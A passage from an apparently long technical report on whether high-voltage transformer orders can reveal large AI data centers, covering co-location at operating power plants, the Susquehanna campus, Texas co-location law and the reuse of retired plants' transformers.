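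It could not carry the larger project in the New York queue. Interconnection.fyi's *Yates County, New York Interconnection Queue Projects* lists an active "Greenidge 200 MW Data Center Project", nearly twice the generator's output. If Greenidge builds it, the project will almost certainly need more high-voltage transformers.

### In the high-voltage switchyard

A cluster that connects after the step-up transformer receives power at transmission voltage and has to step the voltage back down. A presentation published by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) shows the usual layout for a behind-the-meter customer. A transmission line runs to step-down transformers with three windings, which deliver 34.5 kV to the customer's cables. Two of the three windings typically supply separate sets of switchgear, which limits the fault current in each.

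The order signal should work normally here, because a 1,200 MW cluster needs about 1,260 MVA, or nine step-down transformers of 150 MVA each, not counting spares. It would also need new breakers and protective relays, and perhaps an extension of the switchyard's busbars. The exception is a plant that already has suitable step-down transformers to spare, as at the Susquehanna nuclear plant. The history of the data center there needs separate treatment.

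Connecting in a plant's switchyard mainly saves a developer transmission line and time. Constellation, the largest US owner of nuclear plants, argues that supplying large loads from existing plants reduces the need for extensive interconnection facilities and greatly shortens the wait to connect. The company profits from such deals, but the claim is plausible because a plant's switchyard already has strong transmission lines. However, the claim only concerns the network upstream of the data center, which still needs transformers to lower the voltage.

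The two Pennsylvania mining sites show how a project at a power plant can come to rely on the grid as it grows. Bitfarms, which agreed to buy Stronghold, intended to build data centers alongside the plants. According to Power Magazine, it expected the existing grid connections to allow twice as much power for mining. Utility Dive puts the potential expansion at up to 955 MW, nearly six times the plants' combined output. Most of that power would have to come over transmission lines, and the sites would need step-down transformers to use it.

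### Auxiliary and start-up transformers

Every large plant also has transformers that lower voltage. An auxiliary transformer takes a small share of the generator's output to run the plant's pumps, fans and controls. A start-up transformer supplies the same equipment from the grid when the generator is off. In many designs, the start-up transformer carries little or no load for most of the year, so it can look like idle capacity.

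Start-up transformers have little capacity. A thermal power plant typically uses a few percent of its own output, so a 1,000 MW unit might have start-up transformers totaling some tens of MVA. Many deliver power at 4.16 kV, and at that voltage 10 MW takes nearly 1,500 amperes, which is awkward to carry beyond the plant. A developer could add a small medium-voltage transformer to raise the voltage, but the total would still be a few tens of megawatts, enough for perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 H100s.

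Nuclear plants have even less capacity to offer, because these transformers are part of the safety system and a data center that used them would be drawing on the plant's emergency supply. According to the NRC's account of the McGuire proposal, federal rules require two circuits from the grid to supply vital equipment if the plant loses all its own alternating-current power, and one of them has to be available within seconds. According to NRC documents, a New York plant supplied from the Scriba substation has two independent 115 kV circuits feeding 13.8 kV switchgear. A third source can replace either circuit, but the operator may then have to limit how much station equipment runs on it.

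Fossil-fuel plants face no such rule, but they still need to be able to restart. According to the Greenidge filing, the plant already had a station service transformer, but its owner planned a new tap on the generator bus for the data center. The existing transformer was probably too small. Auxiliary transformers are therefore a minor source of capacity at working plants, and would matter more where a generating unit has closed and no longer needs its own supply.

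### Which deals include a cable

Technology companies have signed many agreements with operating plants since 2024, and headlines often describe the plants as "powering" data centers. Most of these agreements are power purchase agreements, which fix who buys the electricity and at what price. The buyer's data center may be beside the plant or several states away. For the order signal only the physical connection matters:

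| Agreement or site | Amount | Likely physical arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra and Meta, three nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | 2,609 MW | Contract for grid power |
| Constellation and Google, nuclear expansion in the PJM region | 890 MW | Probably a contract for grid power |
| Constellation and Amazon, Calvert Cliffs in Maryland | 190 MW | Probably a contract for grid power |
| Vistra and Amazon, Comanche Peak in Texas | Up to 1,200 MW | Not established |
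| Calpine and CyrusOne, Thad Hill gas plant in Texas | 190 MW | Data center beside the plant, voltage not established |
| Stronghold's mines, Scrubgrass and Panther Creek | Plants of 85 and 80 MW | At the plants, voltage not established |
| Greenidge's mine | About 50 MW | Tap at generator voltage |

The Meta agreement is the easiest to classify because Meta's data centers will draw power from the grid. The Energy Mag's *Vistra, Meta Strike 20-Year Nuclear Power Deal Amid Rising AI Demand* (2026) reports that the agreement covers the Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley plants, including output that Vistra plans to add through upgrades. No single data center could sit beside all three, and Asianet Newsable describes the power as flowing into the PJM grid. Wherever Meta's data centers are, they will take power from that grid through step-down transformers, as other data centers do.

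Constellation's two recent agreements are a better test because one names a single plant. Constellation (2026) announced on September 30 that Amazon would buy power for 20 years under an agreement adding 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs. Within a week, it had signed a 20-year agreement with Google for 890 MW, according to *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026). Together, the agreements support almost 1.1 GW of nuclear expansion. Amazon's money will help enlarge Calvert Cliffs, but this doesn't require Amazon to put a cluster there, because the added power can leave through the plant's switchyard with the rest of its output.

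These agreements could even add to transformer orders. If an upgraded reactor produces more power than its step-up transformer can carry, the plant's owner has to buy a larger one. A monitor would then see an order for a nuclear plant in Maryland, while the clusters meant to use the power might be in Virginia or Ohio, with separate orders for step-down transformers.

Comanche Peak is harder to classify. When Vistra announced the agreement in September 2025, it described the buyer only as a large, investment-grade company, according to the American Public Power Association. Deliveries are due to begin in the last quarter of 2027 and reach the full 1,200 MW by 2032. World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants* (2026) identifies the buyer as Amazon Web Services. The five-year increase could fit either a campus that opens in stages or purchases for several sites.

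Even a campus at the plant's fence would probably need new transformers. Amazon is buying 1,200 MW from Comanche Peak, half of the plant's 2,400 MW capacity. At 24 kV, that would be a current of about 30,000 amperes, far too much for ordinary medium-voltage switchgear. EPRI also recommends high-voltage connections at nuclear plants. A switchyard connection would require the nine or more step-down transformers calculated above.

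The 2025 Calpine agreement is smaller and more clearly involves a physical connection to the plant. CyrusOne, a data center company, plans to build next to Calpine's Thad Hill plant in Bosque County. One or more gas turbine generators could in principle supply the 190 MW load at generator voltage, through several circuits. A switchyard connection is more likely, though, because it would let the data center draw power when those turbines are off.

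The three agreements that look like contracts for grid power add up to about 3,700 MW, enough for roughly 3 million H100s. Counting them as clusters that avoid transformer orders would greatly exaggerate the gap. The one mine with a documented tap at generator voltage is about one-seventieth that size.

### What Texas requires

In 2025, Texas enacted Senate Bill 6, a law specifically about large loads that join existing generators. It applies to net-metering arrangements, in which the grid's meter records only the difference between what the plant generates and what the load beside it uses. A presentation by Moorty in *Co-Located Electricity Generation, Data Centers, and Opportunities for Flexibility* describes the law's requirements and the rules of ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid.

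When a new large load wants such an arrangement with a generator that was registered with ERCOT on September 1, 2025, the process has two steps:

1. ERCOT studies the effect on the transmission system and on whether the state will have enough generation.
2. The Public Utility Commission reviews the study, then approves the arrangement, denies it or imposes conditions.

The commission must also require that the existing generation be available to the grid ahead of an emergency, so a data center cannot simply remove a power plant from the system. The commission may set the size at which a load counts as large, but no higher than 75 MW.

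Approval may be for a smaller load than the developer requested. ERCOT tests whether the grid could still operate reliably after losing one major element, such as a line or generator, and then after losing a second. Moorty notes that a load beside a generator may fail these tests at the requested size, because the grid must be able to serve it when the generator is lost. A load that agrees to reduce its use when instructed may get a higher limit.

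A monitor with no transformer order to go on could use the grid operator's studies of new loads instead. Under its interim rules in late 2025, ERCOT studied new loads of 75 MW or more, or 20 MW or more if they were at a generator. A cluster of about 17,000 H100s at a power plant would have met the 20 MW threshold. The studies include short-circuit calculations, which depend on the transformers between the load and the grid, so ERCOT's files should show whether a site uses step-down transformers or taps power at generator voltage.

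There is still little evidence of how strictly Texas will apply the law to individual plants. By late 2025 the commission had opened a rulemaking on co-location with existing generators, Project 58479, and others on large-load standards and forecasts. The wider connection process was then delayed. *Existing power plants are 'bedrock' in supplying data centers* (Howland, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Constellation expected "Batch Zero", ERCOT's first attempt to study large loads as a group, to resume without meaningful delay. Vistra supported the pause, and its chief executive wanted ERCOT to remove weaker projects from the queue (DiGangi, 2026, *Vistra supports Texas data center pause, execs say*).

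Comanche Peak was operating long before the law's cutoff date. If Amazon connects a new large load there behind the meter, ERCOT will have to study the arrangement and the commission will have to rule on it. If Amazon buys the plant's power but connects the data center elsewhere as an ordinary grid customer, it will go through the standard large-load process instead of the net-metering review.

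## The Susquehanna data center: what was reused and what was bought

The best-known American example of co-location, the siting of a large load at or beside a power plant, is at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Salem Township, Pennsylvania. Talen Energy, which runs the plant, developed a data center campus there under the name Cumulus and sold it to Amazon in March 2024 for $650 million. The campus still needed new grid equipment even though it took its power behind the meter, from the plant's own lines, and Talen had ordered three new substations for it in 2021.

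### The 2021 order

T&D World's *Linxon Wins Substation Order for Data Center in Pennsylvania* (2021) reports that the contractor Linxon would design, equip and build all three substations on undeveloped land near the reactors. The order included a 500/69 kV station and 230/69 kV equipment. Linxon would use products from Hitachi Energy, a large maker of transformers and switchgear.

Lowering 500 or 230 kV to 69 kV takes high-voltage transformers. The substations were on new sites, so Talen could not have reused transformers already there. Hitachi Energy made the switchgear, but the announcement does not give the transformers' manufacturer, number or ratings.

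The planned load gives a rough idea of their size. Talen later described a design that could send 960 MW to the campus, which would require about 1,010 MVA of transformers. PPL Electric Utilities, the local utility, uses 170 MVA units for similar work. PJM's *Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee Supplemental Projects* (2026) lists two planned 230/69 kV replacements of that size, at an estimated $7.1 million each. If Talen split the 960 MW evenly between two stations and used units of the same rating, each station would need three, or four with a spare, for a total of six to eight large power transformers. Talen may have bought fewer in 2021, because the 960 MW design involved later modifications.

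A campus supplied at 69 kV almost certainly needs a second set of high-voltage transformers, beyond those in the new substations, to step the power down to medium voltage. Each one may be only a few tens of MVA. Power then passes through two high-voltage transformers on its way to the computer halls, compared with one at an ordinary data center. For 960 MW, the two stages together would need about 2,020 MVA of transformer capacity before spares.

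A developer might accept the extra stage because it makes power easier to move around a large campus. Carrying 480 MW takes about 4,200 amperes at 69 kV and twice that at 34.5 kV.

The announcement also contained a clue that the campus would grow. T&D World reported that the planned 400,000-square-foot data center campus would use only part of the substations' power. At 250 watts per square foot, a reasonable density for a data center designed in 2021, those buildings would use about 100 MW. A monitor who compared that estimate with the transformers' ratings could have asked what the remaining capacity was for.

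### How much power the campus could take

The plant's connection to the grid depends on an agreement between Talen's nuclear subsidiary, PPL and the regional grid operator, PJM. Changes to the agreement's standard terms need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) describes how the data center came to be included in it.

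In April 2021 PJM filed an agreement to study the effect of connecting "large data center loads" to the reactors. A 2023 amendment allowed Talen to put up to 150 MW behind each of the two reactors if it gave up a matching amount of its right to send power to the grid. In early 2024 Talen gave up 148 MW of those rights at Unit 1. FERC lists Unit 1's capacity as 1,260 MW and its rights as 1,099 MW, after subtracting 148 MW for the data center and 13 MW for the reactor's performance. Unit 2 lost only the 13 MW, so the agreement still assigned it no data center load.

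PJM asked FERC in June 2024 to raise the total limit from 300 to 480 MW. News reports and filings also mention several larger amounts, which refer to different things:

| Power | Date | What it refers to | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 2023 | Limit behind the meter, 150 MW per reactor | 250,000 |
| 480 MW | June 2024 | Higher limit that PJM asked FERC to approve | 400,000 |
| 960 MW | 2024 | What the modified equipment could physically deliver | 800,000 |
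| 1,920 MW | June 2025 | Talen's new power contract with Amazon | 1.6 million |
| 120 MW | 2026 | Planned initial load as an ordinary grid customer | 100,000 |
| 1,440 MW | 2030 | Planned load as an ordinary grid customer | 1.2 million |

PJM stopped at 480 MW because its studies found that the plant could supply that much without a material effect on the transmission system. Any more would cause what PJM calls generation deliverability violations, which roughly means that the network could no longer reliably carry power from the region's plants to its customers. Talen could use the full 960 MW only after someone resolved those violations, for example by upgrading the grid.

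The equipment was therefore designed for twice the load that PJM would accept. A monitor who estimated the cluster's size from its transformers would have gotten a number closer to Talen's long-term plan than to the legal limit. Relying on the agreement would have shown the limit, but the monitor might then have missed how quickly the site could grow once the grid allowed it.

### What happened when a reactor stopped

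The campus tapped the 230 and 500 kV lines that run from the plant to PPL's switchyards, downstream of the step-up transformers, rather than connecting at the generators' own voltage. Those lines also connect to the grid, so if a reactor shut down, grid power could flow backward along them to the data center.

Under the 2023 agreement, Talen had to install protection that would disconnect the data center when the reactor supplying it stopped, much as Greenidge did for its bitcoin mine. The 2024 amendment would have let the other reactor take over, but Talen could not automate the transfer. It would first have needed to get PJM's permission and, in some circumstances, buy replacement capacity for the grid.

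PPL worried that the protection might fail. In a July 2024 submission to FERC, which PPL Electric Utilities (2025) later attached to its answers to state regulators, it warned that a load previously "invisible" to it could appear without notice during a reactor outage. The amendment required real-time metering of the data center and gave PPL the right to disconnect the plant after an unauthorized withdrawal, so PPL supported it despite its doubts about co-location in general.

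### Why FERC rejected the larger arrangement

Two large utilities, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected that the arrangement could shift between $58 million and $140 million in costs to other customers. They argued that the data center would still benefit from the grid, which helps keep voltage and frequency steady, without paying the usual transmission charges. PPL thought the estimate was too high because it assumed that the data center would otherwise pay PPL's retail rates.

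FERC rejected the amendment in November 2024 by two votes to one. PJM was legally required to show that each departure from its standard terms was necessary, and the majority found that it had not. FERC's chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented, arguing that the rejection was a step backward for grid reliability and national security. FERC upheld its decision in April 2025.

The rejection left the earlier 300 MW limit in place, so the data center could keep operating behind the meter. It also kept the weaker safeguards that had worried PPL. The commissioners' vote did not affect the substations.

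In June 2025 Talen and Amazon signed a new contract for up to 1,920 MW, about three-quarters of the plant's capacity. World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership* reports that the existing arrangement would move to the front of the meter once PPL reconfigured its transmission lines. Amazon would then be an ordinary grid customer, though its campus would still be next to the reactors.

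### New lines to existing substations

PPL Electric Utilities (2025) set out the physical changes in an August 2025 application to Pennsylvania's utility regulator. PPL would build short lines from its switchyards to three substations that belonged to the customer:

| Customer's substation | Voltages | Status in August 2025 | New line from PPL | Planned start of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS01 | 230/69 kV | Existing | 1.5 miles at 230 kV | April 2026 |
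| SS02 | 500/69 kV | Existing | 0.2 miles at 500 kV | April 2027 |
| SS0X | 230/34 kV | New | Two circuits of 0.4 miles at 230 kV | April 2028 |

SS01 and SS02 match the voltages in Linxon's order, so they are very probably two of the substations that Talen bought in 2021. One paragraph of PPL's application calls SS02 new, but the rest of the document and the regulator's decision call it existing. The third Linxon substation is harder to trace. It could be part of what PPL calls SS01, or Talen may have changed its plans. It is unlikely to be SS0X, which PPL lists as a future facility and whose lower voltage differs from the one in the order.

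The change gives SS01 a new supply line but keeps its transformers. Unit 1 sends its power across the Susquehanna River to PPL's 230 kV switchyard on the east bank. Until the change, SS01 takes its share on the west bank, before the power reaches the switchyard. Afterward, all of the reactor's output goes to the switchyard, and the new line carries power for the data center back across the river to SS01, where the same transformers lower it to 69 kV.

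PPL could not simply attach a meter to the old connection, because its standards do not allow customers to tap its lines partway along. A customer of this size needs its own connection at a switchyard. PPL considered a different switchyard for SS01, but a line from there would have had to pass under 500 kV lines in three places.

The project involves 2.1 miles of new routes, changes to three existing lines and 29 new steel poles. PPL Electric Utilities estimated the cost at $30.2 million, of which the customer would pay $26.8 million. According to PPL, the remaining $3.4 million covers switchyard upgrades and communications fiber. PPL's work includes lines, poles and terminal equipment, while the customer builds and owns the substations. A monitor checking PPL's orders for this project would probably find no transformers.

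The change matters much more for metering and charges. PPL would meter the campus as a large customer and count its demand in planning the grid. The campus would also share the cost of the transmission network. PPL estimated that adding the full 1,440 MW would lower the transmission charge for households from about 3.3 to 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, because the network's cost would be spread over more demand. Exelon and American Electric Power had complained about a cost shift in nearly the opposite direction.

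### How far the switch has gone

If PPL has kept to its schedule, at most SS01 has moved to the front of the meter as of December 2026. SS02 is due to move to its new line in April 2027, and SS0X is due to receive power in 2028.

SS01 probably moved in spring 2026, but the evidence is indirect. PPL planned to disconnect it from the plant's line while Unit 1 was shut down for maintenance, which happens about every two years, so the next opportunity after that spring would be in 2028. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission approved the lines in its *Order* (2025) on September 25, 2025, as early as PPL had hoped. Talen Energy discussed Unit 1's refueling outage as part of its spring maintenance season in its *TLN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), so PPL appears to have had both the permission and the outage it needed.

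The state's records do not confirm that PPL finished the work. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Docket Number A-2025-3056806* (2025), the online file for the case, had no entries after September 2025 when last updated in June 2026. This gap is weak evidence of a delay, because the regulator asked PPL to report the final cost only after completing the whole project, which would be in 2028 at the earliest.

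### The federal rules for other sites

FERC took up the wider question in a separate case, docket EL25-49, opened in February 2025. In December 2025 it found that PJM's rules for loads at power plants were too unclear to be fair, and ordered PJM to offer these loads new types of transmission service. One lets a customer reserve and pay for a fixed amount of firm grid power while the plant next door supplies the rest. Others provide grid power that PJM can interrupt, either as a permanent arrangement or only until PJM finishes the upgrades that firm service requires.

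These options could make co-location more common in PJM's region by giving developers a clearer idea of what they will pay, but they should have little effect on the order signal. Suppose a 500 MW data center connects to a plant's 230 kV switchyard and reserves only 100 MW from the grid. Its step-down transformers still have to carry 500 MW, because the plant's power also arrives at 230 kV. With the smaller reservation, the grid company might avoid building a new line, but the developer would need just as many transformers.

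### What a monitor could have learned, and when

The order signal mostly worked at Susquehanna. Linxon's order became public 29 months before Amazon bought the campus. It specified the data center project, the township and the transformers' voltages, which would have helped a monitor find the site long before it held a large AI cluster.

Amazon's name could not have appeared in the factory's records of the order. Even Talen's name might have been missing, because Linxon handled procurement and could have bought the transformers itself. A monitor would need to record each transformer's destination and check again when the site changed hands.

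SS0X is a place to look for a more recent transformer order. If the two older substations can together supply 960 MW, SS0X would have to supply the other 480 MW of the load planned for 2030. That would require at least 505 MVA of transformers, or four 170 MVA units if one is a spare. With the average wait of 128 weeks, the customer would have had to order them by mid-October 2025 to have them on site by April 2028, and earlier to leave time for installation. That is about when PPL applied to the state, so in this case a monitor with access to order books might have had little more warning than one who read utility filings. The order could be older if Amazon or Talen had already bought transformers without specifying a site.

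Nearby projects show how hard it can be to match a utility's transformer to one customer. PJM lists a new 500/230 kV transformer at the Susquehanna switchyard, made up of three 250 MVA single-phase units. PPL first proposed it as part of a project to serve an unnamed customer in Hazleton, whose load would reach about 1,000 MW in 2030. By May 2026, PPL planned to connect the transformer's 230 kV side to a different switchyard, built for another unnamed customer, in Berwick, with a planned load of 1,500 MW.

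That transformer is separate from the Amazon lines in PPL's 2025 application. PJM's plan still listed it as conceptual in May 2026 but scheduled it to enter service a year later, less than half the average wait for a new unit. Either PPL had ordered it before finalizing the plan, or PPL had another source for it, or the date was optimistic. If PPL ordered it early, the factory's records would have shown 750 MVA of new capacity for Susquehanna before anyone had decided which customer's switchyard it would feed.

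## Retired power stations: which equipment is still usable

Operating plants like Susquehanna rarely have idle high-voltage transformers, but closed ones may. A large coal unit's step-up transformer can carry several hundred megawatts. If a data center could draw grid power through it, the developer might not need to order a high-voltage transformer. Whether this works depends on what equipment is still at the site, who owns it, and how well a transformer designed to send power to the grid works in reverse.

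### What a closed plant leaves behind

| What is left | Usual owner | After the plant closes |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission lines | Grid company | Usually stay in service, because they also link other parts of the grid |
| Switchyard | Grid company, sometimes jointly with the plant's owner | Often stays in service for the same reason |
| Step-up transformers | Plant's owner | Stand idle, or go to another site or a scrapyard |
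| Start-up transformers | Plant's owner | Often keep supplying lights and pumps during demolition |
| Interconnection rights | Plant's owner, under a contract with the grid operator | Expire unless the owner reuses or transfers them in time |

Equipment ownership varies from plant to plant. In much of the Southeast, one utility owns both the plants and the grid, so it can offer a developer the whole connection. In states that have separated the two businesses, such as Pennsylvania and New York, the buyer of a closed plant usually gets its transformers but has to negotiate with the grid company to use the line.

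It is unclear how often owners sell, move or scrap the transformers, but prices suggest that an owner would much rather sell a working one than scrap it. By Yao and Dvorkin's averages, an 800 MVA unit contains about 53 tons of copper, worth roughly half a million dollars at $10,000 a ton. *A single transformer weighing 250 tons crossed an ocean and a bay* (Albero Rojas, 2026) gives a price of $9.88 million for each new transformer at Crane, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant preparing to restart.

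A used step-up transformer is hard to sell because its lower voltage matches a particular generator, and moving it can cost more than buying it. Utility Dive reports that an early figure of about $100 million for Crane's transformer included indirect costs such as upgrading a bridge and taking apart a security checkpoint on the route. Crusoe's refurbished units show that some transformers leave closed plants for AI projects, but the largest ones probably either stay where they are or go for scrap. Demolition contractors often keep the scrap metal as part of their payment, so a monitor cannot assume that a plant's transformers survived the demolition.

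Start-up transformers are smaller than step-up transformers but easier to reuse because they already lower the voltage. Once a plant no longer has to restart, a developer could use the full capacity of its start-up transformers. A 50 MVA unit could supply about 47 MW, enough for roughly 40,000 H100s. If it has stayed in use during demolition, it may be in better condition than a step-up transformer that has been switched off for years.

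### Running a step-up transformer in reverse

Builders of new plants already run step-up transformers in reverse, drawing grid power through them to supply pumps and controls before the generator first turns. This step, called backfeed, involves tens of megawatts at most, whereas a data center would load the transformer heavily for years.

Take a coal unit of about 700 MW whose 800 MVA transformer raises 22 kV to 345 kV. At a power factor of 0.95, the transformer could deliver 760 MW to a data center, enough for about 630,000 H100s. The current on the 22 kV side would be:

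- at full load, 800,000 kVA / (1.732 × 22 kV) ≈ 21,000 amperes;
- in a short circuit, 21,000 / 0.12 ≈ 175,000 amperes, if the transformer's opposition to current is a typical 12%.

The plant's isolated-phase bus can carry the full-load current, because it used to carry about as much from the generator. Ordinary switchgear cannot, so the developer would have to divide the power among at least six circuits. The short-circuit current is a bigger problem. The grid's lines would reduce it somewhat, but it could still be more than twice what the strongest common medium-voltage switchgear can interrupt.

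Coal plants usually connected their auxiliary transformers to the bus without separate breakers, so if one failed, relays shut down the whole unit. A data center could use the same arrangement with eight 100 MVA transformers, which would raise the voltage from 22 to 34.5 kV to distribute power around the site. They would also limit the fault current on the 34.5 kV side to about 15,000 amperes, well within the range of standard switchgear. But a fault in any of the eight would black out the entire site until someone isolated the failed transformer. Breakers made for generators can interrupt much larger currents, but they are expensive.

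The eight medium-voltage transformers total 800 MVA, as much as a new site of the same size would order, so a monitor searching order books by MVA would have a good chance of noticing them.

A site could also do without this second set if it had a current-limiting reactor on each circuit and distribution transformers that accept 22 kV. Several Asian countries distribute power at 22 kV, so factories can readily build small transformers for it. The site would need at least 320 of them at 2.5 MVA each. It would then order only small transformers, though for a voltage that is unusual in the United States.

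Keeping the voltage steady without the generator takes extra equipment, because operators usually can't change a step-up transformer's taps under load. The 22 kV supply would drop by about 4% between no load and full load. Designers also often wind a step-up transformer for slightly more than the grid's voltage, to make up for the voltage lost inside it during export. When the transformer instead draws power from the grid, this winding makes the voltage on the lower side too low. A transformer wound for 22/355 kV on a 345 kV grid would deliver about 21.4 kV with no load and 20.4 kV at full load. Changing the taps once could recover most of the difference, and capacitor banks or second-stage transformers with taps that work under load could handle the rest.

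The generator also provided the connection to ground on the 22 kV side. Without it, a single cable fault to ground might produce too little current to trip the relays, while raising the voltage on the other two conductors by about 70%. Engineers can solve this with a small grounding transformer. They would also have to replace or reset the relays designed to protect a generator, and find a new power supply for the main transformer's cooling fans and pumps, which normally run on the plant's own electricity.

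A transformer may be too old to reuse. Owners commonly plan for a large transformer to last 30 to 40 years, and many retired coal units are older than that. However, an old transformer may still pass insulation tests, and some old plants have fairly new transformers because the originals failed.

Even if the transformer is in good condition, the site depends on it alone. If it failed, a new step-up transformer would take 143 weeks to arrive, based on Wood Mackenzie's 2025 average. A plant with two identical coal units would be safer, because either unit's transformer could carry the full 760 MW.

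For the example above, the developer's shopping list would look like this:

| Equipment | Reused or bought | What transformer makers' order books would contain |
|---|---|---|
| 345 kV line and breakers | Reused, if the grid company agrees | Nothing |
| 800 MVA step-up transformer | Reused in reverse | Only the original order |
| Second-stage transformers, 22/34.5 kV | Bought, unless the site distributes power at 22 kV | Up to 800 MVA of medium-voltage units |
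| Grounding transformer | Bought | One small unit |
| Distribution transformers | Bought | At least 320 small units |
| Switchgear, relays, reactors or capacitors | Bought | Nothing |

The example shows that reverse supply is technically plausible at several hundred megawatts. None of the projects described below is known to work this way.

### What studies of coal-site reuse cover

Studies of closed coal plants mostly treat the grid connection as a single asset, so they are of limited help on transformers. The most relevant is *Redeveloping Coal Power Plants* (2024), a short guide from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research center. It describes what remains after a closure as physical infrastructure and the rights to use it. PNNL expects reusing a connection to be faster and cheaper than building one, but warns that a new load may need a grid study and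 "potentially some equipment upgrades."

PNNL outlines three ways to redevelop a site, which differ in the transformers they may require. A data center can draw grid power through the old connection while its owner buys clean energy from elsewhere. This needs step-down capacity, either new or from the plant's existing transformers. A solar farm or battery can use the connection instead, which may require ordering a step-up transformer, but the site then has no AI cluster. The third option puts both a data center and new generation on the site. It could require both kinds of transformer, or neither if all the power stays at medium voltage.

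Engineers who work on such sites also expect some new equipment. Benedict, DiTullio and Duero say in *Former Power Plant Sites Prime for Data Center Development* that earlier grid studies often need updating, which usually takes less time than starting a new one at an undeveloped site. The updated study may show that the substation or the route of a power line needs to change. They write for GAI, a consultancy that sells services for such sites and so has reason to be positive about them.

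Replacing a coal plant with a nuclear reactor on the same site could cut the nuclear project's costs by 7% to 26%, according to a Purdue University estimate reported in WHYY's *Big Tech’s soaring energy demands are making coal-fired power plant sites attractive*. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research organization, estimated savings of 15% to 35% on the site itself and about 10% next to a coal plant, where a project could share transmission equipment, roads and buildings and avoid some permits.

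These estimates combine many kinds of savings, so we can't tell from them how much the transformers contribute. A reactor would also use a coal unit's step-up transformer in its original direction. Even if a reactor could reuse it, a data center's engineers would still have to deal with the voltage, grounding and fault-current problems of running it in reverse.

### What real projects reused and bought

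Crane is the clearest case because its owner, Constellation, has announced what it bought. Constellation is restarting the plant's original reactor, Unit 1 of Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019. Constellation (2025) reported in February that the restart required three new main power transformers and that it had awarded the contract. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TMI owner says Pa. nuclear plant is on track to reopen* (2026) reports that the manufacturer is Hyundai, in South Korea, and that Constellation will install two and keep the third as a spare. Each of the two must be rated at about 440 MVA to carry the plant's 835 MW, so the order totals at least 1,300 MVA with the spare.

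Combs (2026), in *Microsoft-backed Three Mile Island reboot meets data centre backlash*, reports that the first transformer, which weighs 262 metric tons, arrived in August 2026, about 78 weeks after Constellation's announcement. The full wait was longer, because the company had awarded the contract before the announcement, but it may well have been less than the 143-week average.

Constellation ordered the transformers about five years after Unit 1 closed, so a monitor should be careful about assuming a recently closed plant has usable ones, even when its owner considers the reactor and generator worth restoring. The order is also poor evidence of a nearby cluster. Microsoft has agreed to buy power equal to the plant's entire output for 20 years, but The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that this doesn't mean it will run wires to new data centers nearby.

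Homer City, the former coal plant in western Pennsylvania, is a much larger project that keeps less of the old plant. The owners say much of the critical infrastructure is already in place, including substations and transmission lines to the mid-Atlantic and New York grids (Levy, 2025, *Pennsylvania just demolished its largest coal plant*). They demolished the remaining cooling towers and smokestacks in March 2025. They plan seven gas turbines totaling up to 4.5 GW, and WPXI reported in November 2026 that the first two were in place (*Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment as development of $10B project*).

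The old transformers could carry only part of the project's 4.5 GW. *Pennsylvania's largest coal-burning power plant to be transformed* (Persall) gives the coal plant's capacity as 1,888 MW, from two units that opened in 1969 and a third in 1977. Transformers for that output would total around 2,000 MVA, while 4.5 GW needs more than 4,700 MVA. Each new generator will produce about 640 MW, too much to distribute at medium voltage with ordinary equipment. The project will almost certainly need large new step-up transformers, and probably step-down ones for the data centers.

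The developer is also building new switchgear. Homer City Redevelopment (2026) announced in April that the first structure to go up on the site would house gas-insulated switchgear, a compact type insulated with pressurized gas. Some of the nearby grid may also need work. PJM has studied rebuilding about 11 miles of 230 kV line between Homer City and Shelocta, though possibly for a different project.

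Transformer orders might have given a monitor little advance warning of Homer City. If a step-up transformer arrived at the end of 2027 after a 143-week wait, the developer would have ordered it in April 2025, the same month it announced the campus. It would have ordered units needed earlier in 2027 before then, but the buyer would have looked like an ordinary gas plant, especially since the plant will also send power to the grid, as Axios' *Homer City plant will boost local power supply* (2026) reports.

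Lake Mariner, in western New York, takes grid power at a closed coal plant, which makes it closer to the case that would worry a monitor. TeraWulf, the campus's developer, describes it as the site of the former 700 MW Somerset plant. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s Lake Mariner Campus* reports that the plant closed in 2020 and that two 345 kV lines and substation equipment remain in use. The campus began with bitcoin mining, now serves AI customers, and may eventually reach 750 MW.

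It is unclear whether the reused substation equipment includes transformers, or whether any of them carry power in reverse. The planned size suggests that reuse alone would not be enough. A 750 MW load needs about 790 MVA of transformer capacity, slightly more than a 700 MW coal unit would normally need for its entire output, which leaves no transformer as a spare. TeraWulf may have started with old equipment and ordered new transformers as the site grew. Data Center Frontier lists more than $290 million of purchases from the equipment maker Schneider Electric and its subsidiary Motivair, but these are for backup power, cooling, racks and monitoring inside the data center.

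TeraWulf has since also bought the Morgantown power station in Maryland, including its electrical infrastructure, with about 210 MW still operating and room to expand to as much as 1 GW (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2026). The operating generators still need their own transformers. A monitor would have to find out which other transformers came with the sale and what condition they are in. The same questions apply at Conesville, a large coal plant in Ohio that closed in 2020.

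Widows Creek, in Alabama, is the oldest of these cases. PNNL reports that the coal plant retired in 2015 and that Google chose the site for a data center the same year. Google built next to the plant, on land owned by the utility, and reused the plant's grid connection. Google may have installed new step-down transformers, so the project is evidence that a data center can take over a coal plant's connection, but not that it can reuse the plant's transformers.

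| Site | Closed | What the project reuses | Known purchases | New high-voltage transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | 2019 | Reactor and generator | Three main transformers | Yes, at least 1,300 MVA |
| Homer City | 2023 | Transmission lines and substations | Seven gas turbines, switchgear | Almost certainly |
| Lake Mariner | 2020 | 345 kV lines and substation equipment | Backup power, cooling and racks | Not established, but likely at full size |
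| Widows Creek | 2015 | Point of connection | A new data center | Not established |

### Rights to send power and rights to draw it

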